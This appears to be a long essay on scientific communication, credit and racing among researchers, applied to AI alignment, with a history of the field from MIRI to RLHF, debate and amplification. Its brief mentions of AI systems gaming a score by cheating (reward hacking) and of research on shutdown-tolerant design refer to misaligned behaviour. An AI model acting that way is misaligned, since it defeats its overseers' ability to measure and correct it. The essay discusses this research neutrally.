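Researchers in these models exchange raw results, but real researchers also exchange conclusions, often without the evidence behind them. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compared three kinds of communication under the same conditions. Ten simulated researchers spent 100 rounds collecting evidence about one hypothesis. Depending on the simulation, they passed on each piece of evidence, averaged their degrees of belief with those of their neighbours, or announced only whether they thought the hypothesis was true.

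Sharing evidence worked best when everybody interpreted it correctly, and averaging also beat working alone. Announcing opinions generally did worse than not communicating. Listeners treated each announcement as a new experiment, so an opinion that a neighbour repeated every round could count as many pieces of evidence. Real people are presumably less naive, and Assaad regards this standard way of modelling testimony as too crude to represent good scientific communication.

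The success of evidence sharing in Assaad's model is compatible with Zollman's result. Sharing everything is dangerous only if researchers can respond to a run of bad results by stopping their investigation, and Assaad's researchers keep collecting evidence about the hypothesis whatever they believe.

Zollman's survey also describes how rational people can go wrong by hearing one another's opinions. A bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles, and people take turns to draw three in private and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, after three people have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which already cancels your evidence, and the other two announcements make red slightly more likely. So you say "red" too, and so does everyone after you, even though nobody has learned anything from your draw. Groups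 in experiments largely behave this way, but some participants trust their own draw over the others' announcements. This may make their own answers less accurate, but it gives better information to the people who come later.

### Keeping approaches alive without hiding results

Smaldino, Moser, Pérez Velilla and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, found the same trade-off in several kinds of model. Some of these models represent a problem as a landscape in which higher ground is a better solution. A person who accepts only small improvements can get stuck on a low hill, and if members of a group copy one another too quickly, they may all get stuck on the same one.

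They propose that prolonging transient diversity by any means will improve the solution a group finally agrees on, but the group will take longer to agree. Different starting points, infrequent contact, and reluctance to copy a solution that is only slightly better can all prolong diversity. In one model, groups also found better solutions when people made mistakes in copying parts of one another's solutions.

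The agreement among so many models is good evidence that the mechanism is general, but the models share the assumptions that people can compare solutions directly, agree on which is better, and all want the group to succeed. Smaldino and colleagues list these assumptions as limits on what we can learn from the models. They also note that the benefits of different mechanisms do not simply add together, and that fast communication may be better when something else already keeps the group diverse.

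Wu and O'Connor ask which of these mechanisms researchers should use. Several involve confirmation bias, distrust between groups or ignoring some people's work, and they reject a number of them as impractical or unethical. They are also wary of reducing communication. As Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out, less communication helps mainly when good data is scarce, and it works by keeping that data from people who could use it.

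Their preferred methods include promoting research by people their field tends to ignore, requiring companies to share their research, and having funders support a few approaches that are less promising. If a funder had paid the most optimistic of Zollman's four researchers to keep testing the new treatment, all four could have shared every result and would eventually have learned that it was better, without anyone being stubborn or badly informed. The funder would still have had to decide when to stop, because the same policy would waste money if the new treatment were worse.

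Paying for exploration also deals with an incentive problem. Everyone benefits when somebody tests an unlikely approach, but each researcher would rather somebody else did it. Wu and O'Connor suggest long grants for laboratories that cannot easily switch topics, and compensation for people who accept a lower chance of discovery. They also suggest that when experts disagree about which approaches are promising, funders could choose partly by lottery, perhaps after rejecting clearly weak proposals.

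### Evidence from history and experiments

Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting the relevant kind. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause of ulcers, a finding that later won them a Nobel Prize. On the usual account, Palmer's study had persuaded the whole field to abandon the right hypothesis, so it might have been better if fewer people had read it.

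Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, used digital text analysis to study the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier attempts to link particular bacteria to ulcers had failed to replicate, and doctors had an apparently successful operation that reduced stomach acid. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find. Their work removes the best-known example of Zollman's mechanism, but does not show that the mechanism never operates.

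Experiments with people give mixed results. Smaldino and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, in which fully connected groups did best on a problem with a single good solution. When there were several tempting but inferior solutions, groups did better with mostly local links and a few distant ones.

Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six to combine ingredients into a potion that would stop a virus. A successful potion became an ingredient for later ones, so early choices affected what a group could make afterwards. In some groups all six members saw every discovery, while in others people worked in smaller teams with only partial contact. None of the fully connected groups escaped the limits set by their early choices, but more than half of the partially connected groups did. However, the task favours groups that develop separate lines of work and later combine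 them, and many research problems may not have that structure.

Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite in 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Participants searched a hidden landscape for the highest payoff. Each could see three others, and the networks differed in how quickly information could spread through the group. Faster networks did better, even though the landscape had misleading peaks, which should have favoured slower ones. Because everyone had the same number of neighbours, the experiment tested the speed of communication, not its density. Zollman's survey cites it among experiments where limiting information sometimes helped, but Wu and O'Connor, and Smaldino and colleagues, rightly count it as evidence against limiting information.

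Smaldino and colleagues think the participants kept trying different strategies even when they were well connected. An experiment by Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) supports this explanation, since its participants noticed what their neighbours were doing and avoided repeating it. Human researchers may therefore need less help than simulated ones to stay diverse, but a team of AI agents running on the same model might not differ as much.

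How often people communicate may matter as much as how many others they hear from. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of points. Some participants saw the others' solutions in every round, some saw them occasionally and some never did. Constant contact raised the average quality of solutions but made groups less likely to find the shortest route. Groups with occasional contact had a high average and also found the shortest route about as often as people working alone. This suggests that group members can learn from one another without exploring much less, although a research field is far larger than these groups and works on its problems for much longer.

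The closest evidence from real science comes from Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), who studied about 51,000 published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity. They compared the claims with the results of a separate programme of large-scale automated experiments. For about 2,500 claims with more than one published finding, they also examined the community behind each claim. Claims from centralised communities, in which the same authors appeared on many papers and used similar methods, were less likely to replicate than claims from more independent teams with more varied methods.

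Teams in a centralised community share authors, methods and perhaps mistakes. Any of these could explain why their claims replicated less often, since the study was not an experiment on communication. The result is better evidence for independent testing than for limiting what researchers hear from one another. Two teams can read each other's papers and still provide separate checks if they use different data and techniques.

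### Forums and shared offices in alignment

Many alignment researchers read the same websites, such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people publish research and argue about it. Shared offices, including Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, bring together people from different organisations. Researchers can easily learn about new work and find collaborators through these sites and offices, but one person's opinion of an agenda can also easily reach most of the people who might have worked on it.

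The models give most reason for concern about small agendas. A field of several hundred people is large by Zollman's standards, but a new agenda may have only three or four researchers and a few noisy experiments. If they all hear about a disappointing early result, they may all leave. An established agenda with dozens of researchers is much less vulnerable, because someone will probably produce better evidence before everyone leaves.

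Cutting off communication would be a poor response. Alignment researchers may have little time, and Jonard and colleagues found that shorter deadlines favour denser networks. Some researchers also hold strong views about which agendas can work. If they are stubborn enough to ignore a few bad results, their stubbornness already gives the field some diversity, and isolating them would mainly make it harder for evidence to change their minds.

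Researchers would do better to change what they share and when. Forum posts that include data, code and failed experiments give readers something to check. When a post only calls an agenda hopeless, the writer may be repeating a judgment heard from someone else in the office, and readers who have heard it from five people may have only one person's evidence. Funders and research managers could ask people to write down their assessments before discussing them, so that the first speaker does not influence the others. Teams in a shared office could also work separately for some weeks between discussions, as in the experiment with occasional contact.

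Changing how much researchers hear from one another will not produce agreement if the evidence cannot distinguish good agendas from bad ones. Zollman's simulated researchers have such evidence, but the researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues still disagreed after discussing the proposals. Without such evidence, an agenda may survive because it deserves more time or because nobody knows how to show that it has failed. Making the forum more open or more restricted would not determine which reason applies.

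Funders can still keep several agendas going while everyone publishes freely, but only if the funders do not all follow the same opinions. If they read the same posts and consult the same few experts as the researchers, they may withdraw money from an unpopular agenda just as its last researchers are losing confidence. A multi-year grant, with the conditions for ending it agreed in advance, would give the agenda some protection from a single bad result.

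## 2011 to 2025: what rivals share and how racing changes the work

By the summer of 1958 the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out the principle of the laser but had not built one. They could publish the idea or keep it secret to get a head start on building the device. They published and applied for a patent, which they won because another inventor, Gould, did not file a similar application until the following March. But their paper also started a race among American laboratories and helped the competitors a good deal, and in May 1960 someone else, Maiman, built the first working laser.

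Boyer's *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (2013) uses this case to ask what a scientist who wants credit should do with an intermediate result. The network models assume that results reach a researcher's contacts automatically, but rivals can decide what to share.

### Publishing a step or keeping the lead

In Boyer's model, two equally able scientists work through a chain of steps in a fixed order. Whoever publishes a step first gets the credit for it, and the other can then start on the next step. If all the steps are equally hard and earn equal credit, even a selfish scientist does better by publishing each step as soon as it is solved than by saving them all for the end.

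The two-step case shows why. Suppose the steps are hard, they earn credit v₁ and v₂, and scientist A has just finished the first. If A publishes, A gets v₁ and an even chance of v₂, which is worth v₁ + v₂/2 on average. If A says nothing, there is an even chance that A finishes the second step before B finishes the first, and A then collects credit for both. Otherwise B catches up and publishes the first step, and A is left with an even chance of v₂. Secrecy is therefore worth

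½(v₁ + v₂) + ½(v₂/2) = v₁/2 + 3v₂/4

on average, which beats publishing only if v₂ is more than twice v₁. Boyer proves a similar result for difficulty. If the steps earn equal credit, secrecy pays when the second is more than about twice as easy as the first.

Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, extended the analysis to any number of scientists and stages. ("Communism" was Merton's name for the norm that scientists share their findings.) Scientist i takes an average time of 1/λᵢⱼ to complete stage j, which earns credit cⱼ. Heesen proved that if

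cⱼλᵢⱼ ≥ cₖλᵢₖ

for every scientist and every pair of stages with j before k, the only stable outcome is that everybody publishes every stage as soon as they finish it. The product cλ is credit per unit of expected working time, so the condition is that later stages do not pay better for the effort than earlier ones.

In one of Heesen's examples, two stages are worth 16 units of credit each, and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both publish everything, the faster one expects 24 units and the slower one 8. The faster one would prefer that neither published, because the split would then be 27 and 5. But the slower one could then get 8.75 instead of 5 by publishing, and the faster one would do best to publish too.

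In the other example, the scientists are equally fast, but the second stage takes a third as long as the first and earns the same credit. Both now keep the first stage secret. Each still expects 16 units, so neither gains, and the work takes longer. If one person takes an average of a year to finish the first stage and four months to finish the second, the two of them complete both stages in an average of eight months when they share and nine and a half when they don't.

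Heesen expects the condition to hold in most research, but gives two ways it could fail. Scientists tend to reward a result for its usefulness, which may have little to do with its difficulty, and whoever completes the last step may get a large part of the credit. The theorem also covers only publishable results. Raw data and details of method earn almost no credit, so the theorem gives scientists no reason to share them. Heesen proposes giving credit for smaller contributions. Boyer likewise argues that if a journal began to accept half-steps, scientists ought to publish them.

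The Alignment Forum already works a little like Boyer's imaginary journal, because researchers can post a partial result there and be known for it. How much this encourages sharing depends on whether employers and funders give credit for such posts.

### Whether sharing needs an agreement

Strevens argues in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* that the priority rule gives scientists every reason to publish after a discovery but keep quiet before it. They would all be better off if everyone shared, but each would do better still by keeping quiet while the others shared. Strevens therefore explains the norm of sharing as a contract that self-interested scientists would be willing to sign.

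Much of the disagreement with Heesen comes from the assumption in Heesen's game that somebody always completes the project. The total credit is therefore fixed, and one scientist's gain is another's loss. In Strevens's model the project may fail, and sharing increases the total credit scientists can expect by making it more likely that someone will succeed. Heesen accepts that allowing for failure is arguably more realistic, and leaves open whether credit for intermediate results would still be enough to make people share in that case.

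Heesen also proposes a test based on who objects most when a scientist withholds a result. If sharing rests on a contract, it should be the scientist's direct competitors. In Heesen's game those competitors benefit from the secrecy, so the strongest objections should come from people on neighbouring projects who wanted to use the result.

Credit may explain why rivals publish results that are worth a paper, while they may need an agreement to share data and half-formed ideas. Such an agreement is easiest to reach when sharing helps everyone about equally. A group has less reason to sign if it thinks it is well ahead, or that its data would help a rival more than the rival's data would help it.

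Surveys suggest that scientists both share and withhold unpublished results. Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure Of Scientific Results*, asked 7,103 academic researchers in nine fields whether they disclosed results before publication. In seven of the fields, most did. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* describes a survey in which 68% of respondents were very willing to share with other academics, but about 30% had withheld unpublished results at least once in the previous three years, mostly to protect their own or their students' ability to publish. About half agreed at least partly that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority.

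Companies have more to lose from sharing results. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* models a firm that is ahead in a two-stage race. Disclosing its progress may persuade a rival to give up, but it also helps a rival that stays. The leader may hide everything if the two firms would compete strongly in the eventual market. If they would compete only weakly, it discloses results that are promising enough, though it may still hide the very best ones.

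An AI company is in the second position when it develops a technique that makes a model both safer and more useful to customers. Most of the reward comes from selling the finished system, so Heesen's condition fails as well. A finding that gives no company an advantage, such as a way to test for deception, should be much easier to share. Commercial rivalry may therefore affect which alignment results companies publish more than how many they publish.

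Researchers may also keep results secret for safety rather than for credit or profit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, decided in 2018 to keep most new results private because it feared they might speed up the development of dangerous systems.

### Why researchers repeat one another's failures

A failed attempt can save other people years of work, but it rarely earns much credit. In Boyer's two-step calculation, a researcher whose first step earns no credit never gains by publishing it if it helps a competitor.

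*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start on the same risky project, which may lead to a valuable product or a dead end. Either firm can switch to a safer project with a smaller payoff. Each firm can see when its rival succeeds, but not when it fails. A firm that reaches the dead end switches to the safer project without telling its rival, because a rival still working on the risky project is not competing for the safer one.

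This wastes effort in two ways. The rival goes on with work that the first firm knows is useless. A firm may also abandon a good project too early, because it takes a rival's silence as bad news. If neither firm has announced anything after t months, the rival may simply be slow, or it may have failed and moved on. A firm that began with belief μ₀ that the project is good now has the belief

μ₀/(1 + (1 − μ₀)λt)

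where λ is the rival's monthly rate of discovery.

Akcigit and Liu worked through an example with drug industry figures, using a 17% chance that a risky project is good and a rate of 6.5% a month for the stronger firm. After three years of silence, the weaker firm puts the chance that the project is good at about 6% and switches to the safer one. If a planner made both firms share what they learned, they would spend an average of 11 years of research on risky projects for each successful drug. Without sharing, they spend 14.9 years, and the cost per drug rises from $382 million to $499 million.

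Even slight competition is enough to cause the loss. If the safer project would bring in just one dollar more than it costs, a firm still gains by hiding its failure, and the two firms together lose about $19 million, or 12% of what they could have achieved. But with only a dollar at stake, a firm has little reason to hide the failure. Akcigit and Liu calculated that a neutral body could get firms to report dead ends by making them pay each other just 50 and 20 cents for doing so. When the safer project was worth $10 million more than it cost, payments of $4.7 million and $1.8 million recovered about $22 million.

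Akcigit and Liu do not propose this as a practical scheme, partly because the right payments depend on details that nobody outside the model would know. The scheme also requires firms to prove that they have reached a dead end. A drug company can show that a compound is toxic, but an alignment team whose method has failed on two AI models may not know whether the idea is wrong, the models were too weak or the team made a mistake. A report that includes the code and the conditions of the failure would still be useful to the next team, and funders could pay for it without deciding whether the agenda is a dead end.

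Academic researchers may leave failures unpublished just because writing them up takes time. If so, the problem is easier to fix than if they were trying to mislead their rivals, because a modest reward would be enough to get them to publish. Akcigit and Liu use the Polymath Project as an example of what sharing failures can achieve. The mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work on an unsolved problem on a blog. Twenty-seven people contributed over 800 comments, including many wrong turns that others could then avoid, and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days.

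### How racing changes the choice of problem

Rivalry also affects what researchers work on. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, describe two distortions among competing firms. Firms race for easy but less valuable inventions, and they work on difficult ones when these let them keep more of the value.

Some invented numbers illustrate the first distortion. Suppose two laboratories can each develop a treatment worth 6 in one year or a better one worth 10 in two years, and whichever treatment comes first takes the whole market. If both work on the better treatment, each can expect 5. But a laboratory that switches to the quick one will finish first and get 6. Once one has switched, the other must do the same to get anything. Both then develop the quick treatment, with an expected value of 3 each, and patients get the worse treatment.

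A prize for the best treatment would not necessarily help, since the judges would see only the quick one. Bryan and Lemus argue that a policy can correct these distortions only if it accounts for inventions that firms could have made but did not. In an earlier abstract, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they also say that patents and prizes may do worse than no policy. Anyone who judged alignment research by its published papers would face the same difficulty, because they would see the results of a quick method that works on today's models but not what a slower agenda that nobody started would have produced.

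Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, deal with crowding. Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems, one worth z_H and the other worth less, z_L. One person solves either problem with probability p, and two people on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p because they partly duplicate each other. A planner would put both on the better problem only if

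(q − p)z_H ≥ p·z_L

because the second person adds only q − p. Two competitors who expect equal shares both choose it if

½q·z_H ≥ p·z_L

which is a weaker condition, since q/2 is larger than q − p. If p is 0.5, q is 0.75 and the problems are worth 16 and 10, both choose the better problem, where each expects 6, although either would expect 5 from the other one. The total expected value is 12, and it would be 13 if they split up.

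The same effect of equal shares left too few of Kitcher's prize-seekers on the weaker method. Hopenhayn and Squintani add an effect over time, which they think can matter far more. A planner can leave a good problem for next year, when it will still be worth solving, but competitors expect someone else to take it before then, so they solve the best problems too soon. When one competitor solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to move to a new one and learn it, so the total effort spent on switching grows with the size of the crowd. People keep joining the attractive problems until each person gains no more from them than from the worst problem anyone is willing to work on.

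Crowding happens in the model even when inventors receive the full value of what they invent. Patents do not prevent it, because they grant rights over solutions, while inventors crowd into problems that are still open. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidies for the less attractive lines of research. The model assumes everyone knows what each problem is worth, so it fits a well-defined technical problem in alignment better than a choice between whole agendas.

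### What racing does to the work itself

The best evidence on scientific races comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing a paper about it, and the archive usually keeps the structure confidential until the paper appears. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore find cases in which two teams had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's.

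The figures in Stein's thesis on the effects of being scooped come from this work, which Hill and Stein published in 2025 as *Scooped!*. The paper compares winners and losers of the same race. Both teams had practically finished the same discovery, so differences in topic importance or in ability to complete the work can explain much less of the later citation gap than they could if the papers were unrelated. The faster team might still have been somewhat better. The sample also leaves out teams that heard of a rival's result early and gave up before depositing anything, and these teams may have lost much more than a fifth of their citations.

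Their other study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), concerns the quality of the work. A scientist who spends another month on a project can improve it, but risks being scooped by somebody who publishes first. Suppose that another month would add 2% to the credit for a paper and that being scooped would reduce it by 20%. The extra month is worthwhile if the risk of being scooped during it is below about 10%. A scientist who believed that being scooped meant losing all the credit would stop if the risk were above about 2%. Scientists who overestimate the penalty can therefore rush even when it is mild.

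Hill and Stein predicted that the most promising projects would attract the most competitors, and so would be the most rushed and the lowest in quality. To test this, they used what scientists already knew about each protein to estimate how many citations its structure was likely to attract. The archive includes objective measures of quality, such as how detailed a structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. Structures with more potential did attract more competition, and teams finished them faster and at lower quality.

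Promising proteins might be harder to work with, which would lower quality even without a race. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which were funded to determine large numbers of structures and whose staff had less need to publish first. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality of work on promising proteins, these groups should have shown the same fall in quality as others. Their fall was smaller, which supports the view that competition caused part of it. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because the groups may also have differed in their methods and in the proteins they chose. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures since the archive opened in 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

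Together, the two studies give mixed evidence on rivalry. The penalty for finishing second is mild enough that the second team's work is far from wasted, and determining the same structure again can be a useful check. But rivalry seems to have reduced quality most for the most important proteins. Alignment has no archive that scores the quality of each paper, so a rushed result may be harder to notice, and other teams may build on it before anyone repeats the work.

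### Early disclosure and extra competitors

Structural biologists all try to find the same answer, so their races are little help in judging whether rivals will try different approaches. Programming contests provide some evidence. For *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a contest in which 733 participants wrote software for a problem in computational biology. They divided the participants into matched, separate groups. In some groups, people could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, and in others all solutions stayed secret until the end. A computer scored each solution.

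Fewer people took part under early disclosure than under secrecy, and they made less effort, as one would expect if people are less keen to work on something a rival can copy. Average performance was still better under early disclosure, because participants concentrated on improving the approaches that were already scoring well. Under secrecy, people tried a wider range of approaches and their scores varied more.

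So early disclosure led to more reuse and less variety than secrecy did. Reuse was unusually safe in this experiment because everyone could see from the score which solution to copy. If early results were a poor guide to later ones, as they may be for alignment methods meant for much stronger systems, the same disclosure could draw people to the wrong approach. The experiment was also short, and nobody's career depended on it. Still, it undermines the hope that a field can require everyone to share partial work immediately without losing effort or variety.

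The same group also studied how many competitors a contest should have. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 software contests. More competitors made each participant try less hard, presumably because the chance of winning fell, but also made it more likely that someone would find an exceptionally good solution. When people had a fair idea of what would work, the loss of effort was the larger effect. When problems were more uncertain, the loss of effort was smaller, and the better chance of an exceptional solution outweighed it.

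Adding competitors improves the best result only if their attempts differ enough. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten independent attempts is on average about 0.38 standard deviations higher than the best of five. Suppose that going from five to ten competitors lowers everyone's average score by 5 points. The best score then rises only if the standard deviation is above about 13 points. If the extra competitors all copy the same approach, their scores will be too similar for the best score to rise.

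These contests used existing problems with clear scores, and the researchers did not always control the number of competitors, so the result is weaker evidence of causation than the disclosure experiment. Still, it gives a reason to welcome new groups in areas of alignment where nobody knows which approach will work, provided they try something different. It gives much less reason to add another team to a method that many teams already understand well.

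A contest organiser can also use scores to pick the best of ten entries, but funders choosing among alignment proposals usually have no scores. For problems whose solutions can be graded by their results, though, a funder could let many teams work separately for a few weeks, score their solutions and then publish all the code, including the failures, for everyone to build on.

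## 2000 to 2022: from one institute to three companies using the same method

For about its first 15 years, the alignment field was too small for researchers to crowd into the same approach or race for credit. It consisted mainly of two institutes, whose founders set most of the research agenda.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, in July 2000. Its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky described the design features and cognitive architecture he thought a benevolent system would need. At first the institute wanted to build such a system as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed a more intelligent machine would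 also be more moral. He later decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to making AI safe.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It began with three paid researchers besides Bostrom and worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its researchers. It sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. AI became a main subject after 2009. That year, Bostrom started a book about threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

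FHI's researchers considered several ways to control an advanced AI, such as isolating it from the world or having it learn people's values from their behaviour. MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013. The two institutes collaborated more than they competed, and in 2015 FHI's Armstrong and three MIRI researchers wrote a paper on how to design systems that let people correct or shut them down.

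AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the two spent $1.75 million between them in 2014 and did almost all the work in the field. MIRI's technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, although this was already the most successful approach to AI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists only four technical safety organisations that started before 2016, including DeepMind, which was founded to build AI.

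Alignment researchers neglected neural networks partly because so few people worked on the problem, and most of those who did were philosophers and mathematicians. Kitcher's high-minded chemists, by contrast, neglected a method because they all chose the one with better odds. Competition for credit could hardly have corrected the neglect in alignment, because a neural network researcher who moved into the field in 2010 would have had a whole approach to themselves, but few colleagues would have given them any credit for it. Sandberg remembers "sneers of derision" at many of FHI's topics, and says that its researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly to show sceptics that the subject was a real science.

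### New funders and joint papers

The range of agendas widened as funding grew. After a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave grants to academics for safety research. AI Impacts estimates that spending roughly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, to $6.6 million, and that by then more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, most of them tiny. MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows, while DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. These figures are rough and partly based on conversations with researchers. AI Impacts concluded that the field still needed more people who could lead work on agendas other than MIRI's.

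It named one such agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from June 2016 by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described five problems that machine learning researchers could study in existing systems:

- How can a system do its task without harmful side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase?
- How can developers stop it from getting a high score by cheating?
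- How can people supervise it when they have time to check only a little of its work?
- How can it explore new actions safely?
- How can it cope with situations unlike those it trained on?

A machine learning researcher could work on any of these without learning MIRI's mathematics or accepting its view of the future, so the paper made the field easier to enter. Researchers from four organisations wrote it, and their collaboration widened the range of options.

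The Center for Human-Compatible AI also opened in 2016, at Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of events in the field, records a $5.6 million grant to it from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. The centre studied how machines could learn what people want, for instance by watching how people behave. In March 2017 the same funder gave OpenAI $30 million, more than four times what AI Impacts thought the whole field had spent in 2016. However, that grant was for general support and not only for safety.

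Three months later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI wrote it with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, along with Tom Brown. Their method works in a loop:

1. A system tries out some behaviour, and a person watches two short clips of it and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips so that its scores predict the person's choices.
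3. The system practises whatever earns a high score, and the person compares new clips.

If the reward model gives clip A a total score of R_A and clip B a total of R_B, it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

so equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. It would have been hard to write down a formula for a good backflip, but easy to recognise one.

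### Three proposals in 2018

This method depends on people being able to recognise good work. Between May and November 2018, researchers published three proposals for what to do when people can't.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested having two models argue before a human judge. In one example, a model states how many primes there are below a trillion and how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The first model then divides that half in the same way, and so on. After about 40 rounds, the models disagree about a single number, and a judge who could never have counted all the primes can check whether that number is prime.

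In theory, perfect debaters could let a judge with limited time settle any question that a computer could answer with limited memory (the class of problems called PSPACE). With real models, debate works only if lying is harder than exposing a lie. Irving and colleagues said experiments would have to establish whether it is. In their own experiment, two programs debated which digit a picture showed. They argued by revealing pixels to the judge, a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

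In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, and copies of a model answer them. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained the model to give the combined answer directly, then used the improved model on harder questions. If every question breaks into three, a model that has learned to skip four levels of breakdown gives directly an answer that would otherwise require 81 small ones.

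Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The models learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program replaced the human expert, so, as they pointed out, the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can break up real problems.

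*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed extending the 2017 method to more complex tasks. In the version called recursive reward modelling, people first use the method to train assistants, which then help them judge harder work. For example, someone judging a novel might have one assistant summarise the plot and another look for contradictions.

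These were not independent discoveries. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the first two papers, and three of the third paper's authors had written the 2017 paper with them. Irving and colleagues called debate closely related to amplification and described how to combine the two. Christiano and colleagues thought the largest conceptual difference was who answers the smaller questions. In amplification, separate copies of the model answer them, while in debate a debater trained to defend one side does. For many applications, they also expected to learn a reward function from the assisted expert and train the model on it, which is close to what Leike's group proposed a month later.

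There is little sign of a race either. Each group at OpenAI discussed the other's idea in print, whereas people protecting a discovery would have had reason to play down the resemblance. Published papers do not fully record how people got on, but Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, also remembers the ideas as closely connected. In *What just happened?*, he calls them "maybe-probably-equivalent" and says that alignment researchers discussed amplification far more than the other two. Researchers at the two companies were probably working out different versions of one idea in conversation with each other.

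Other organisations soon joined the discussion. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) placed debate alongside amplification and factored cognition, a similar proposal from the research organisation Ought. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger of MIRI, compared the leading proposals, many of which used the basic framework of amplification. Hubinger wrote a separate proposal that combined amplification with debate.

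Such close contact let researchers see exactly where the proposals differed and build hybrids without each group having to rediscover the others' work. But a list of eleven proposals may contain far fewer than eleven independent chances of success. If three proposals each have an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%. Now suppose all three fail unless people can judge hard tasks with help on smaller pieces. If there is a 40% chance that people can, and each proposal then has an independent 50% chance of working, each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 35%. These numbers are invented, and the real proposals also have different weaknesses. A persuasive liar is more of a danger in debate, and an error in a small answer is more of a danger in amplification.

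### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

MIRI took a different approach. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it said it had begun exploring new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors. MIRI hoped the alternative would produce systems that people could understand and align from the start.

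MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained why the institute kept most new results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares, then its executive director, worried mainly that nobody could tell in advance whether an insight about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. He thought an idea like interval arithmetic would be harmless to publish, because it puts reliable limits on the error in a calculation without making anything faster. But probability theory had seemed harmless too, he noted, and it became central to machine learning.

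MIRI's researchers reported that this worry also made them hold back from ideas whose consequences they had not considered, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where nobody would share what was said. Soares added that explaining half-formed ideas took time and did outsiders little good. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

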